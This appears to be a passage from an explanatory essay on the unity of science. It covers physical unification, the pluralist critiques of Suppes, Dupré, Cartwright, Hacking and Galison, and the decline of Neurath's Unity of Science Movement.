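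A unificationist might reply that Maxwell's spinning cells did not exist, so physicists lost no true explanation when he dropped them. Physicists can also explain why a radio aerial works using only Maxwell's equations. But Morrison needs to show only that a theory can become more unified without telling us more about how things happen, and her example supports this.

Her second case from physics is the electroweak theory, which Sheldon Glashow, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam developed in the 1960s. It joins electromagnetism with the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Physicists did not reduce either force to the other. The theory still contains two separate strengths, and physicists have to find the relation between them, which they express as an angle *θ*, by experiment. But once they know the angle, they can predict other things from it. The theory required two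 heavy particles, the W and the Z, with masses related in a simple way:

*M*(W)/*M*(Z) = cos *θ*

Physicists estimated the angle from neutrino collisions, used it to predict the masses of the W and Z particles, and found both particles in 1983 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The W is about 86 times as heavy as a proton, and the Z about 97 times. This is the sort of unification Myrvold describes, since the neutrino collisions carried information about particles nobody had yet detected.

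In 1974 Howard Georgi and Glashow proposed a theory uniting the electroweak force with the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The simplest version, called minimal SU(5) after the symmetry it uses, has one basic force strength instead of three. It also explains why the charges of the electron and the proton cancel exactly, which would otherwise be a puzzling coincidence. But it implies that protons decay, and early calculations put their average lifetime at very roughly 10³⁰ years.

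Physicists can test this by watching many protons at once. The inner part of the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan, 22,500 tonnes of very pure water, contains about 7.5 × 10³³ protons. If protons lasted 10³¹ years on average, about 750 would decay there each year. In 2020 the Super-Kamiokande team reported that they had found no decays of the kind minimal SU(5) makes most likely, and that the lifetime for that decay must be at least 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. Physicists had long given up the theory by then, because smaller detectors had ruled out the predicted lifetimes in the 1980s, and precise measurements in the early 1990s had shown that the three strengths do not meet at a single value at high energies, as minimal SU(5) requires. More complicated unified theories allow longer lifetimes, and some may still be right.

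Minimal SU(5) unified more than the electroweak theory did, but it was false, so physicists can't accept a theory just because it unifies more than its rivals. Unification may still be some evidence for a theory. Minimal SU(5) explained why the proton and electron have equal and opposite charges, which gave physicists a reason to take it seriously, though the failure to detect the proton decays it predicted was a much stronger reason to reject it. Textbooks describe Maxwell's theory at length but leave out most of the unified theories that failed, so nobody can calculate from this history how often unification succeeds.

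Scientists can also make the opposite mistake and reject a unifying explanation that is largely right. In the early twentieth century, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and then drifted apart. Kitcher points out that this would have unified a great deal of evidence about rocks, ancient climates and the distribution of plants and animals. But geologists had an apparently compelling argument that nothing could push a continent through the Earth's crust, and Wegener could not answer it. Most of them regarded drift as an attractive fantasy until the 1960s, when magnetic measurements showed that the sea floor was spreading.

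## Why did some philosophers conclude that science is not unified at all?

Fodor rejected reduction but still thought that the laws of physics cover every event. From the late 1970s, a group of philosophers and historians went further, arguing that the sciences do not share a language, a subject matter or a method. Some of them also doubted that physical laws hold everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) traces this "Stanford School" to an address by Patrick Suppes, a former doctoral student of Ernest Nagel. Its members included Nancy Cartwright, John Dupré, Peter Galison and Ian Hacking.

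The claim that nobody can derive economics from physics is about theories. Showing that nature itself doesn't follow one set of laws takes much stronger evidence, but most of the Stanford School's evidence came from what scientists do.

### Three kinds of unity that Suppes denied

*The Plurality of Science* (Suppes 1981), the published version of an address Suppes gave in 1978, begins with language. Suppes quoted a passage about how nerve cells affect each other's development from a journal meant to explain research to a wider audience. It was full of terms like "presynaptic ChAc activity", and he concluded that only people in neighbouring fields could follow it. He thought the language of experimenters was a greater barrier than the language of theorists. A philosopher can learn to read theoretical papers on quantum mechanics, but experimental papers in any developed branch of physics are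 much harder. A unified theory of physics would therefore remove only a small part of the difficulty. Suppes welcomed this divergence in language and compared it to the variety of political views in a democracy.

But Carnap claimed only that specialists' terms can in principle be traced back to everyday ones. "ChAc activity" is a fairly easy case, since it is the rate at which a certain enzyme produces a chemical that nerve cells use as a signal. Suppes granted that much of Carnap's view was correct but called the reduction "hopelessly vague" even in theory. He had a point, because nobody had carried out such a reduction for a whole science.

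Suppes then denied that the sciences share a subject matter. He argued that we can't reduce everything to the ultimate particles because we don't know what they are, and physicists keep revising their answer. But a reduction can succeed without going all the way down to the ultimate particles. Chemists explain bonds through electrons and nuclei, and those explanations still held after physicists discovered that nuclei contain quarks.

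His other example was quantum chemistry. He thought that nobody would ever solve its problems by direct calculation from the laws of quantum mechanics, just as nobody could program a computer to play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. The amount of information needed grows very quickly with the number of electrons. Suppose a chemist marks 10 possible positions in each of the three directions of space. Describing one electron then takes 10³ numbers, and describing the ten electrons of a water molecule together takes 10³⁰.

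Chess is an awkward comparison for a pluralist, though, because its rules determine which moves win even when nobody can calculate them. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for anyone to work through, but no extra laws take over when the calculation becomes too long. Chemists have also found shortcuts. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a molecule depends only on how densely its electrons are spread through space, which can be described with 10³ numbers on the same grid, however many electrons there are. Nobody knows the exact formula, so chemists use approximations and adjust some of them to fit experiments. Quantum chemistry has kept its own methods, as Suppes expected, but it is far from hopeless.

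Suppes thought unity of method was the most plausible kind of unity, because all sciences use the same arithmetic, calculus and theory of probability. But he argued that this shared mathematics is mostly elementary and explains little about how any particular science works. Psychologists who study the brain use experimental methods that are unfamiliar to psychologists who design school tests, and economists use different statistical tools from both. These are differences of technique, however. Someone who records from brain cells and someone who compares exam questions both have to show that their results are not due to chance, and Suppes gave no example of a science in which researchers don't have to show this.

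Suppes also denied that science is moving towards a finished system. Scientists design theories for particular problems and then move on to new ones. Each theory may improve on the last without science ever reaching a final one, just as the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on increases without approaching a limit. But some increasing sequences do approach a limit, as ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on approaches 1. Suppes's comparison therefore shows that progress doesn't guarantee a final theory, but not that there will never be one.

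Suppes admitted that he would have had to back away from calling incompleteness inevitable if Einstein had found a single theory of all the forces. He added that building such theories had gone out of fashion, even in physics. But Georgi and Glashow had proposed their unified theory of three forces only four years earlier, and in the 1980s many physicists took up string theory, an attempt to include gravity as well.

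The biologist and philosopher Pigliucci (2014) argues that the growth of specialities is evidence against a single system of science, because scientists have produced new theories faster than they have reduced old ones. But reductions usually come later than the theories they reduce. Robert Boyle published his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas in 1662, and physicists took about two centuries to establish that molecules explain it. When science grows rapidly, the number of unreduced theories would therefore rise even if scientists could eventually reduce them all.

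### Onions and lilies

Cooks group onions with garlic and leeks. When Dupré began writing about classification in the early 1980s, many botanists put all three in the lily family, along with tulips. No cook would use a lily bulb as an onion, but Dupré did not think either the cooks or the botanists were mistaken. Cooks can predict that a bulb from their group will smell strongly when cut and turn sweet when fried, while botanists could predict that a plant from theirs would usually have flowers with six petal-like parts.

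Dupré called his view promiscuous realism. It is realism because the similarities between plants exist whether or not anybody notices them, and it is promiscuous because there are many such similarities and no single classification is right for every purpose. Pigliucci takes Dupré to deny that natural kinds exist, but Dupré's examples fit better with the idea that there are a great many.

Biologists need several ways to classify organisms. They often define a species as a population whose members can breed with each other, but bacteria reproduce by dividing, so microbiologists compare their DNA instead. An ecologist who studies damage to oak leaves may group caterpillars with leaf-eating beetles and ignore the adult moths, even though a caterpillar and the moth it becomes are the same animal.

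A critic can accept all these groupings and still believe in one underlying order. Chemists group atomic nuclei by their number of protons, so potassium-39 and potassium-40 belong to the same element. A physicist who studies radioactive decay may group nuclei by their total number of protons and neutrons, because potassium-40 turns into calcium-40 or argon-40 and the total stays at 40. Both groupings are real, and both follow from how many protons and neutrons each nucleus has.

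Botanists have no such pair of numbers for plants, but all plants belong to one history of descent. In the 1990s, DNA comparisons showed that onions are more closely related to daffodils than to lilies, and botanists moved them to a different family. They regarded the move as a correction, which shows that their classification can be wrong about descent. Cooks, who group onions with garlic and leeks, had no reason to change their classification. But biochemists can explain why the cooks' grouping works. Onions, garlic and leeks all inherited an enzyme that produces strong-smelling sulphur compounds when a knife damages their cells.

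Dupré was therefore right that one classification won't serve every purpose. But in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) he wanted to establish much more, including that the behaviour of the smallest particles does not determine everything else. The onion example can't support that conclusion, because cooks and botanists would classify plants differently even if particles did determine everything.

### A banknote in the wind

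In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Cartwright argued that the fundamental laws of physics are false if read as descriptions of what things actually do. According to Newton's law of gravity, two bodies attract each other with a force of *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². By this law alone, two protons would move together, but they also repel each other electrically, about 10³⁶ times as strongly, so they fly apart. A physicist can say that Newton's law describes what the protons would do if no other force acted on them. The law is then true, but hardly anything in the world meets that condition.

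Cartwright later treated such laws as claims about capacities, meaning what things are able to do, whether or not something else interferes. *Against ‘The System’* gives the example of the tiny metal back of an earring that had fallen between the floorboards. Cartwright's daughter went to fetch a magnet that "may just lift it". People can understand and test such a claim without knowing a law that covers every way the magnet might fail.

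Cartwright applies this to Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*. To calculate how something will accelerate, a physicist needs a formula for the force, and only certain descriptions provide one, such as "a mass at distance *r* from another mass" or "a charge at distance *r* from another charge". If none fits, the physicist can still make up a force that gives the right motion, but then the success is no evidence for the theory. Cartwright therefore takes the law to hold only when nothing affects the motion except things that physicists can correctly describe as forces.

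In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright borrowed Neurath's example of a banknote blown about a square in Vienna. Physicists can predict quite well how a steel ball will fall from a tower, but the banknote's path is much harder to predict. The note weighs about a gram, so gravity pulls on it with a force of about 0.01 newtons. A breeze of 3 metres per second pushes on it with about 0.07 newtons if it hits the note face-on and with almost nothing if it hits the edge. The force therefore changes whenever the note twists, and nobody can say where it will land. Cartwright asked what reason we have to believe that Newton's law still governs its motion. She used the term "dappled world" for a world in which laws hold in some places and some events follow no general law.

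Lawrence Sklar and Carl Hoefer, two philosophers of physics who replied to Cartwright in 2003, thought that an event can obey laws even if nobody can trace how it happens. The path of the banknote depends on thousands of small movements of the air that nobody can measure. A computer could simulate a note in gusty air using the same simple laws at every step, and its path would look just as disorderly. Scientists would have good models mainly of simple or well-shielded things whether the world had a single set of laws or was dappled, so the patchiness of their models does not favour either view.

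Physicists have also come closer to modelling the banknote. In 2005 Anders Andersen, Umberto Pesavento and Jane Wang reported experiments in which small aluminium plates fell through water, some fluttering from side to side and others tumbling end over end. They also simulated such plates by solving the equations of fluid motion, and the simulated plates fluttered and tumbled in much the same way.

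The philosopher Peter Lipton presents Cartwright's case as an argument from failure. Scientists have tried and failed to build models for many real situations, and although complete laws might still exist, this history suggests a dappled world. Cartwright is more cautious, writing that neither the striking successes nor the many failures in extending old theories are a good guide to how far a theory will reach. By this standard, we can infer little about banknotes in a city square from the falling plates, but the failures can't count in favour of a dappled world either.

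Sklar also argued that physicists state their fundamental theories without restriction, so if quantum mechanics applies to particles, it applies to everything made of them. Cartwright answers that physicists use many versions of a theory under one name, and that a successful prediction supports only the claims used to make it. People follow this rule when much is at stake, as when engineers build a prototype of a new laser before relying on the design. She adds that the quantum rule for combining two systems assumes that each already has a quantum state. The physicist Willis Lamb, who won a Nobel Prize in 1955, thought that such states occur only in special circumstances, where people or nature have prepared them. Cartwright doesn't claim to know whether he was right.

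Some physical laws have held in tests on very complex systems. Around 1900, the American chemist Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues shut volunteers in a sealed chamber for days at a time and compared the energy in their food, minus what remained in their waste, with the heat and work their bodies produced. On average, the two totals agreed to within 1%. Cartwright could reply that the chamber was a carefully shielded setting. But the scientists had not simplified the person inside, and nobody could have modelled every process in that person's body. Energy was still conserved, which is better evidence that physical laws apply beyond our models than the fact that physicists state them without restriction.

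Teller (2004), in *How We Dapple the World*, agrees with Sklar that foundational theories apply everywhere, but questions Sklar's rejection of a pluralist ontology, the view that more than one account of what exists can be right.

Cartwright's conclusion is milder than her book titles suggest. She argues that a dappled world is possible and that there is good evidence for it, but she advises against betting on such questions unless it is unavoidable. If it is, she would "bet against the system".

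### Styles of reasoning and trading zones

Hacking thought that much of the dispute came from treating unity as one thing. According to *Hacking on Unity* (Pascual-Alba and Navarro, 2023), he distinguished singleness (being the only thing of its kind) from harmonious integration (the way the parts of a concert fit together). He also listed eleven theses about the unity of science, including that there is one reality, that there is one scientific method, and that scientists have often succeeded in unifying theories. He saw no reason to think that any kind of unity extends to all of science.

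His own case for disunity relied on what he called styles of reasoning. He took six of them from the historian Alistair Crombie:

- mathematical proof
- experiment
- modelling by hypothesis
- classification
- probability
- the historical explanation of how things came about

In Hacking's account, each style of reasoning has its own history and its own way of settling questions. Mathematicians can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which no experiment could prove. Pollsters survey a sample to estimate how many voters support a tax, and they give a margin of error that nobody could have calculated before people learned to reason with probabilities.

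Hacking did not reject unification. He admired Maxwell's work and pointed out that instruments can connect sciences, as when biologists began to study cells with a type of microscope that had at first worked only on metals. He also thought that the styles set the sciences apart from morality and the humanities, which lack comparable techniques for keeping their standards stable.

Different styles of reasoning can also correct each other. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was probably about 100 million years old. Many geologists thought that rocks and fossils needed much longer to form. Both groups accepted that their answers had to agree, and measurements of radioactive decay eventually gave an age of about 4.5 billion years.

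Galison, a historian of physics, studied how people cooperate when they don't share a theory. In *Image and Logic* (1997), he described the theorists, experimenters and instrument builders of particle physics as separate communities, each with its own skills and traditions. He called the places where they work together "trading zones". As Cartwright explains the metaphor, islanders and European traders can exchange goods even though they understand those goods quite differently.

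One of Galison's examples comes from the early 1900s, when Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein had very different ideas about the mass of an electron. Abraham thought the electron was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its electromagnetic field. Lorentz thought it became flatter as it moved. Einstein's theory made no assumption about the electron's shape and changed the ideas of space and time instead. All three could still accept that Walter Kaufmann's measurements of how far electric and magnetic fields deflect fast electrons were relevant to their theories.

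Galison concluded that disunity makes physics more stable. When theorists replace a theory, experimenters can carry on with the same instruments and many of the same results, so the whole science does not collapse at once. This explains well how physics survives its revolutions. But the physicists who argued about Kaufmann's results needed a common way to describe the deflections, which is close to what Neurath asked of a unified language. People can also evidently cooperate without a common theory and still end up with one. Kaufmann's own results seemed to favour Abraham's theory, but later measurements fitted the formula that Lorentz and Einstein shared, and physicists abandoned Abraham's.

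### From today's science to the world

The French philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy agrees that science is varied but objects to what Cartwright and Dupré infer from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she accuses both of adopting a metaphysical position from outside scientific practice and of treating scientists' failure so far to unify their theories as a general feature of the world. Ruphy recommends "metaphysical abstinence". She thinks pluralists should say which theories do not reduce to which others, in what field and at what time, much as Nagel had insisted that claims about reducibility need a date.

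The history of optics shows why the date matters. In 1850 a physicist could correctly report that the theories of light and electricity were separate, but would have been wrong to infer that light and electricity were separate in nature, as Maxwell's work showed in the 1860s.

Ruphy's criticism is convincing against Dupré's step from many classifications to a disordered world. It has less force against Cartwright's later, more guarded position, since she also recommends considerable restraint about metaphysical claims. The criticism applies to reductionists too. Cartwright and Sklar agree that we should learn what the world is like from the best available science, and a physicist who infers universal laws from the success of present theories is also drawing metaphysical conclusions from current science.

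The physicist Steven Weinberg once told Pigliucci at a workshop that all knowledge of the world is reducible to physics "in principle", and Pigliucci asked which principle he meant. Pigliucci argues that someone who makes such a claim should be able to outline a proof, as should someone who says that there are infinitely many primes, whereas someone who offers to write out a known prime with 13 million digits needs only time. Sober's argument that physics is complete could serve as such an outline, but it starts from the premise that the physical facts determine all the others, which Dupré denied.

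Much of the Stanford School's practical advice is sensible whether something like the wind is lawless or only very complicated. Lipton reports two recommendations that Cartwright draws from her view. People who want to control events should build situations in which the laws are known to work, and people who want to understand what happens elsewhere should use methods suited to the case. Engineers already do the first when they put sensitive circuits in metal cases to keep out interference. A city that wants to know where litter collects in a windy square will learn more by sending somebody to look than by trying to calculate how the air moves.

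Belief in a single system can still affect research decisions. Cartwright complains that theories supposed to explain everything of a certain kind often get an "extra dollop of support" that their results do not justify. Reviewers choosing between two proposals can avoid this by asking what each theory has already predicted correctly and how similar those situations were to the new one.

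## Was the program refuted, or did it lose its supporters?

When Suppes gave his address in 1978, the organisation that had promoted the unity of science had been gone for about twenty years. In an essay that later appeared in French as *La nouvelle encyclopédie de l'empirisme scientifique*, Neurath had called the theory "logical empiricism" and used "Unity of Science Movement" for its most important practical aims. Between 1945 and 1958, the movement lost its founder, its momentum and finally its meetings. The theory did much better in those years, and Oppenheim and Putnam published their plan for reducing every science to physics as late as 1958. The causes of the movement's end may therefore not explain why philosophers later gave up on reduction.

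### War and exile

The fifth congress opened at Harvard on 3 September 1939, the day Britain and France declared war on Germany. *Horace Kallen's Attack on the Unity of Science* (2005), a chapter of a book by the historian George Reisch, describes the participants gathering around a radio to hear President Roosevelt. They had hoped that a shared scientific outlook would help nations understand each other and plan together.

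At this congress the New York philosopher Horace Kallen, until then a friend of the movement, warned that it was "totalitarian". Kallen was known for arguing that immigrants to the United States should keep their own cultures, and he distrusted unification in science for similar reasons. Neurath answered that he wanted an "orchestration" of the sciences, a word Kallen had used for a society of many cultures. The charge fits Neurath's ideas poorly, since he had rejected a single system. But even his half-joking list of forbidden words could sound sinister in 1939, when the German and Soviet governments were favouring some scientific theories for political reasons.

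In May 1940, as the German army overran the Netherlands, Neurath escaped to England in a lifeboat. The British interned him for several months, after which he settled in Oxford. From 1942 he quarrelled with Carnap by letter over semantics, the study of how words relate to things, which Carnap had taken up along with Alfred Tarski's theory of truth. *Creeping Totalitarianism, Creeping Scholasticism*, another chapter of Reisch's book, reports that Neurath thought semantics would let metaphysics back in, with severe political consequences. They had not settled the matter when Neurath died in December 1945.

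Philipp Frank, a physicist who had succeeded Einstein in Prague, took over as the movement's main organiser. He had sailed to America in the autumn of 1938 for a lecture tour and heard about the Munich agreement on the ship. When German troops occupied Prague the following March, he lost his post and his savings. Reisch and Tuboly's *Reviving the Unity of Science Movement* describes how American colleagues, including the physicist Percy Bridgman, helped him find work at Harvard. It also reports that Arthur Haas, a fellow Viennese physicist, advised him to avoid the word "materialism" in his American lectures because people would find it tactless from a foreigner.

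### Frank's institute

In 1944 Frank started a discussion group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The physicist and historian Gerald Holton joined it as a young man and later served as its secretary. Holton's *On the Vienna Circle in Exile* describes a meeting in March 1945 at which the biologist George Wald spoke about biology and social behaviour. Economists, physicists, a sociologist and an astronomer came to listen, and five of the 33 people present later won Nobel Prizes. At another meeting the group discussed whether the second law of thermodynamics applies to living things. When someone asked whether organisms are anything more than complicated systems of atoms, someone else quoted Russell's quip that it is a political question.

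The group became the Institute for the Unity of Science in 1947, based at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Boston with some funding from the Rockefeller Foundation. Its charter committed it to integrating knowledge and studying the psychological and social background of science. It ran seminars on language and on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and held a national essay contest for students.

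The Institute also needed a journal. William Malisoff, the founding editor of *Philosophy of Science*, died in November 1947, and Reichenbach, who had led the Berlin group of logical empiricists, tried to take over the journal. Dewulf's *The Institutional Stabilization of Philosophy of Science* uses letters to reconstruct what happened next. The journal's subscribers met in Chicago that December, and supporters of Malisoff's collaborator West Churchman outnumbered Frank, Carnap and their friends. Churchman became editor. Gustav Bergmann, a former member of the Vienna Circle, boasted that he had helped keep the journal "out of the hands of Carnap and Reichenbach". Reichenbach wanted the Institute to start its own journal, but he died in 1953 without achieving this.

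According to Holton, the group began to fall apart around 1955, when Frank and Bridgman retired and nobody replaced them as organisers. Meetings continued until 1958. The members then dissolved the Institute and gave its remaining money to *Philosophy of Science* and its association. Holton also mentions intellectual causes. Quine, the later Wittgenstein and the historian Alexandre Koyré had opened up new questions, and American scholars had absorbed so many of the movement's ideas that it no longer seemed distinctive. He doesn't mention politics as a cause.

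### Twenty pamphlets in thirty-two years

Charles Morris later recalled that Neurath had envisioned the *International Encyclopedia of Unified Science* as 26 volumes containing 260 pamphlets. In 1938 *Time* reported that the 20 introductory pamphlets would be out by August 1939.

| Years | Pamphlets published |
|---|---|
| 1938–1939 | 8 |
| 1940–1945 | 2 |
| 1946–1955 | 6 |
| 1956–1970 | 4 |

The last monograph was a bibliography and index. The project produced about 8% of what Neurath had imagined, and it had slowed long before Americans began to worry about Senator McCarthy. The obvious reason for the first delay is the war, which scattered the authors and cut Neurath off from his publisher in Chicago.

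Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a late pamphlet in the *Encyclopedia*, came out in 1962 and became far more famous than the rest. Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a shared framework, or paradigm, and that in a revolution they replace it with another that is partly incommensurable with the first. He denied that physicists can derive Newton's mechanics from Einstein's. Mass is always conserved in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's, so Kuhn thought a derivation would only yield laws that look like Newton's. Feyerabend published a similar objection in the same year.

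Many people later described Kuhn's book as the end of logical empiricism. Carnap, who was still an editor, wrote to Kuhn that he liked the manuscript, so he evidently didn't see it as an attack. In any case, the book appeared four years after Frank's Institute had stopped meeting.

### Did the Cold War end the movement?

Reisch (2005) argues in *How the Cold War Transformed Philosophy of Science* that intellectual, cultural and political pressures in the 1950s together stripped the movement of its politics. Before the war its members had written about planning, education and values, but by 1960 most philosophers of science wrote about the logic of theories. Reisch shows that the FBI took an interest in the refugee philosophers. According to his chapter *Freedom Celebrated* (2005), agents questioned many of Frank's friends and colleagues about him in the early 1950s.

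Frank continued to discuss dialectical materialism, the Soviet Union's official philosophy. At a 1952 colloquium on human behaviour held by his Institute, he announced that anyone who doubted that scientific methods could eventually apply to human nature should raise the objection somewhere else. So if political pressure weakened the movement, it must have done so mainly through people other than Frank, such as colleagues who kept their distance or students who chose safer topics. This is plausible, but the FBI's questions don't show that it happened. Frank turned 70 in 1954 and had only ever been a part-time lecturer at Harvard, so he would probably have had few successors anyway.

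Some evidence also points the other way. In December 1953, when McCarthy was near the height of his power, the Institute helped run a large conference on how scientists validate theories. Holton notes that the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, co-sponsored it. Holton's silence about politics can't settle the question either. He was close to Frank and would have known about the retirements, but people who turned down an invitation out of fear would probably not have told the secretary why.

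Reisch later suggested, in *What a difference a decade makes* (2019), that a postwar debate over what kind of national foundation should fund American science contributed to the movement's decline, before McCarthy. In the 1930s Waldemar Kaempffert, the science editor of the New York Times, had supported Neurath's hope of directing research towards practical goals. After the war he wanted the foundation to follow the values and methods of the Unity of Science Movement. Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, opposed him. Kaempffert lost, and Congress set up the National Science Foundation in 1950.

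Conant's case helps to show that people objected to the planning of research. He had welcomed the Harvard congress in 1939, and in April 1950 he sent greetings to the Institute's first national meeting. He liked the idea of unified knowledge because he thought Harvard's courses were becoming too fragmented, but he did not want anyone to plan research. Neurath had wanted unity largely so that people could plan, so a movement that kept only the part Conant liked had lost much of its original purpose.

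### Grants and journals

Other historians put more weight on what philosophers did to each other. *The National Science Foundation and philosophy of science's withdrawal from social concerns* (Vaesen and Katzav, 2019) argues that logical empiricists who advised the Foundation on grants, along with the editors of two journals, helped push "value-laden" philosophy of science out of the mainstream. Such work examines the moral, social and political values in science or uses such values to judge it. Vaesen and Katzav consider the political climate "at most an indirect contributor".

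The dates of the journals' decisions give their view some support. They and others have found that *The Philosophical Review* stopped publishing speculative philosophy, which tries to go beyond the sciences to a broader picture of reality, around 1948. *The Journal of Philosophy* did so around 1958 and *Philosophy of Science* in 1959. Many of the affected authors also wrote about values. The Senate censured McCarthy in 1954, so if editors had acted mainly from fear of him, the last two changes should have come earlier.

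Vaesen and Katzav listed eighteen philosophers who did some value-laden work and received no grant from the Foundation. Dewulf went through the list in 2021 and accepted only four of them as philosophers of science. He found no document in which anyone tried to keep such work out. In 1952 Reichenbach had even advised the Foundation to support research on the relations between science and society. Dewulf also found a worksheet on which Ernest Nagel, as an adviser, had marked four grant proposals in philosophy of science in 1959:

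| Applicant | Subject | Nagel's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Feigl | Concepts of physical science | Reject |
| Abraham Edel | Variables in social science | Accept |
| Richard Montague | Metamathematics | Accept |
| Robert Mulligan | The evolution of man | Reject |

Dewulf thinks the proposals from Edel and Mulligan could count as value-laden, and Nagel accepted one of them. Nagel also rejected a proposal from Feigl, a prominent logical empiricist. Four proposals are far too few to reveal a pattern, but they count against the idea that Nagel rejected every value-laden project on principle.

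Dewulf's own explanation is that young philosophers learn a field by imitating successful examples. In the 1950s they could learn how to analyse scientific explanation from Carl Hempel, but no philosopher had produced an equally successful model for studying science and society. Neurath was dead, and most of his work was not available in English. Churchman's journal printed many papers on such questions, but few people read them. Richard Rudner became its editor in 1959 and recruited a board of professional philosophers, who developed the topics they already knew.

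Katzav and Vaesen (2022), in *The rise of logical empiricist philosophy of science*, answered by listing sixteen books from 1953 to 1967 that contain value-laden philosophy of science. They also pointed out that Reichenbach's letter described the work of a whole division, which might have employed social scientists for the second task. In print, Reichenbach had said that philosophy adds no content to knowledge and only studies its form.

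The sixteen books show that more people were doing such work than Dewulf acknowledged. But nobody has established how many of the eighteen philosophers without grants applied for one, so the books don't show that the Foundation turned them away. Dewulf notes that the Foundation did not publish records of its advisers' meetings and that most advisers did not keep their reports, so historians may never find out.

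Even if Vaesen and Katzav are right about the grants, they have explained only why philosophers stopped writing about science and society. That was a serious loss for the movement as Neurath had conceived it, but it gave nobody a reason to doubt that psychology reduces to biology. The advisers who supposedly benefited also included Nagel, who wrote the standard account of reduction.

### Two declines

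| Year | Neurath's movement | Reduction to physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Neurath dies | |
| 1947 | Frank's Institute opens | |
| 1958 | The Institute holds its last meetings | Oppenheim and Putnam propose their six levels |
| 1961 | | Nagel publishes *The Structure of Science* |
| 1967 | | Putnam argues that mental states are not brain states |
| 1970 | The last *Encyclopedia* pamphlet appears | |
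| 1974 | | Fodor attacks bridge laws |

Fodor's argument can't have ended the movement, which had held its last meeting sixteen years earlier. He was arguing against Oppenheim and Putnam, whose title he answered in his subtitle, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", and not against Neurath, who had never asked for bridge laws between economics and physics. People objected to Neurath's proposal that scientists share a language and combine their predictions, but nobody refuted it. The movement ended because its founder died, the war scattered its members, Frank grew old, and Americans had little interest in planning science. Political fear may have made all this worse.

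McCarthyism is also a poor explanation for the decline of reductionism, which peaked a few years after the worst of McCarthyism. Politics may even have helped reductionism for a time. In *The Philosophy Scare* (2016), John McCumber argues that anti-communist pressure changed what American philosophy departments taught, and in one chapter he calls reductionism the favoured form of naturalism, roughly the view that nature is all there is. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the "Cold War philosophy" he describes included the view that the sciences form a stack of levels, each reducible to the next.

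If McCumber is right, reductionism might have lost favour in the 1970s because political pressure had eased. The dates would fit, but they would also fit almost any other change of the late 1960s. Oppenheim was also a private scholar with independent means and no university post to protect.

There is better evidence that argument mattered. Putnam co-wrote the 1958 paper, and nine years later he published an argument against one of the reductions he had hoped for in it. He hadn't retired or lost his funding. But one man's change of mind can't explain why a whole profession changed. Lewis had answered Putnam by 1969, and Kim later developed that answer, so philosophers who moved away from reduction were not forced to do so by an unanswered proof. Many of them probably found Fodor's examples convincing, while others were more interested in the details of biology or psychology than in a general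 scheme for all the sciences.

### Can word counts help?

Historians can try to measure such shifts with topic modelling, in which a computer finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles and estimates how much of each year's text belongs to each group. "Gene", "allele" and "selection" might form one group. *What Is This Thing Called Philosophy of Science?* (Malaterre, Chartier and Pulizzotto, 2019) applied this method to the journal *Philosophy of Science* from 1934 to 2015 and found 126 topics. Those concerned with logic and language rose and later fell, while the philosophy of biology grew.

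This method is good at dating changes, and it could test Dewulf's claim that articles on science and society were already scarce or isolated before 1959. It is much less useful for finding causes. If such articles disappeared from the journal after Rudner became editor, authors may have stopped writing them or he may have stopped accepting them, and the published pages would look the same in both cases. Topic models also group articles by subject, not by opinion. Fodor used the word "reduction" constantly, so a wave of papers attacking reductionism could look like a revival of interest in it.

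The text that the computer counted came from a single journal, so it also leaves out three of the main papers. Oppenheim and Putnam's paper appeared in a volume of *Minnesota Studies in the Philosophy of Science*, Putnam's 1967 paper in a collection of conference papers, and Fodor's in the journal *Synthese*.

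## What kinds of unity do philosophers still defend?

Several philosophers still defend some kind of unity, though few expect scientists to derive biology or economics from physics law by law. Angela Potochnik finds unity in the way scientists use each other's evidence, and Tuomas Tahko finds it in a single account of natural kinds. James Ladyman and Don Ross want philosophers to fit the sciences together under the rule that no science may contradict fundamental physics. David Albert and Barry Loewer are closest to the old program, because they think physics determines a probability for everything that can happen.

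### Peacocks and soil microbes

Neurath wanted scientists to combine their predictions without ranking their sciences. In *A Neurathian Conception of the Unity of Science*, Potochnik (2011) keeps this aim and explains why scientists need to cooperate. Most events have causes that several fields study, so evidence about them also comes from several fields.

One of her examples is a 2008 study by Mariko Takahashi and colleagues, who watched a population of peafowl for several years and found that males with longer and more elaborate trains did not mate more often. They also drew on findings from endocrinology that the hormone oestrogen controls whether a bird grows the train, and that peahens generally ignore male plumage that oestrogen controls. DNA comparisons suggested that all peafowl once had bright tails. This evidence changed the question from why peacocks became showy to why peahens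 became dull. Biologists still disagree about the answer, since Marion Petrie had found in the 1990s that males mated less often after she removed some of the eyespots from their trains, but they need evidence from several fields to settle it either way.

On Potochnik's view, evidence can come from any level, whereas reductionists look for explanations only at lower levels. For example, underground microbes affect how well soil conducts electricity, so geophysicists have to allow for them when interpreting measurements, and microbiologists can use geophysical instruments to study them without digging them up.

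The unity Potochnik defends does not depend on whether everything is physical, and multiple realizability does not threaten it. If two fields use the word "gene" differently, their members have more reason to work out how the two uses are related. Sometimes scientists can go further and build a joint model. *Explanations in Cognitive Science* (Milkowski and Hohol 2021) describes this as coordination leading to integration. Potochnik doesn't expect joint models to work everywhere. Genetic models of evolution follow each generation, while some models of whole organisms predict only the long-term outcome, and it is hard to see how anyone could merge them.

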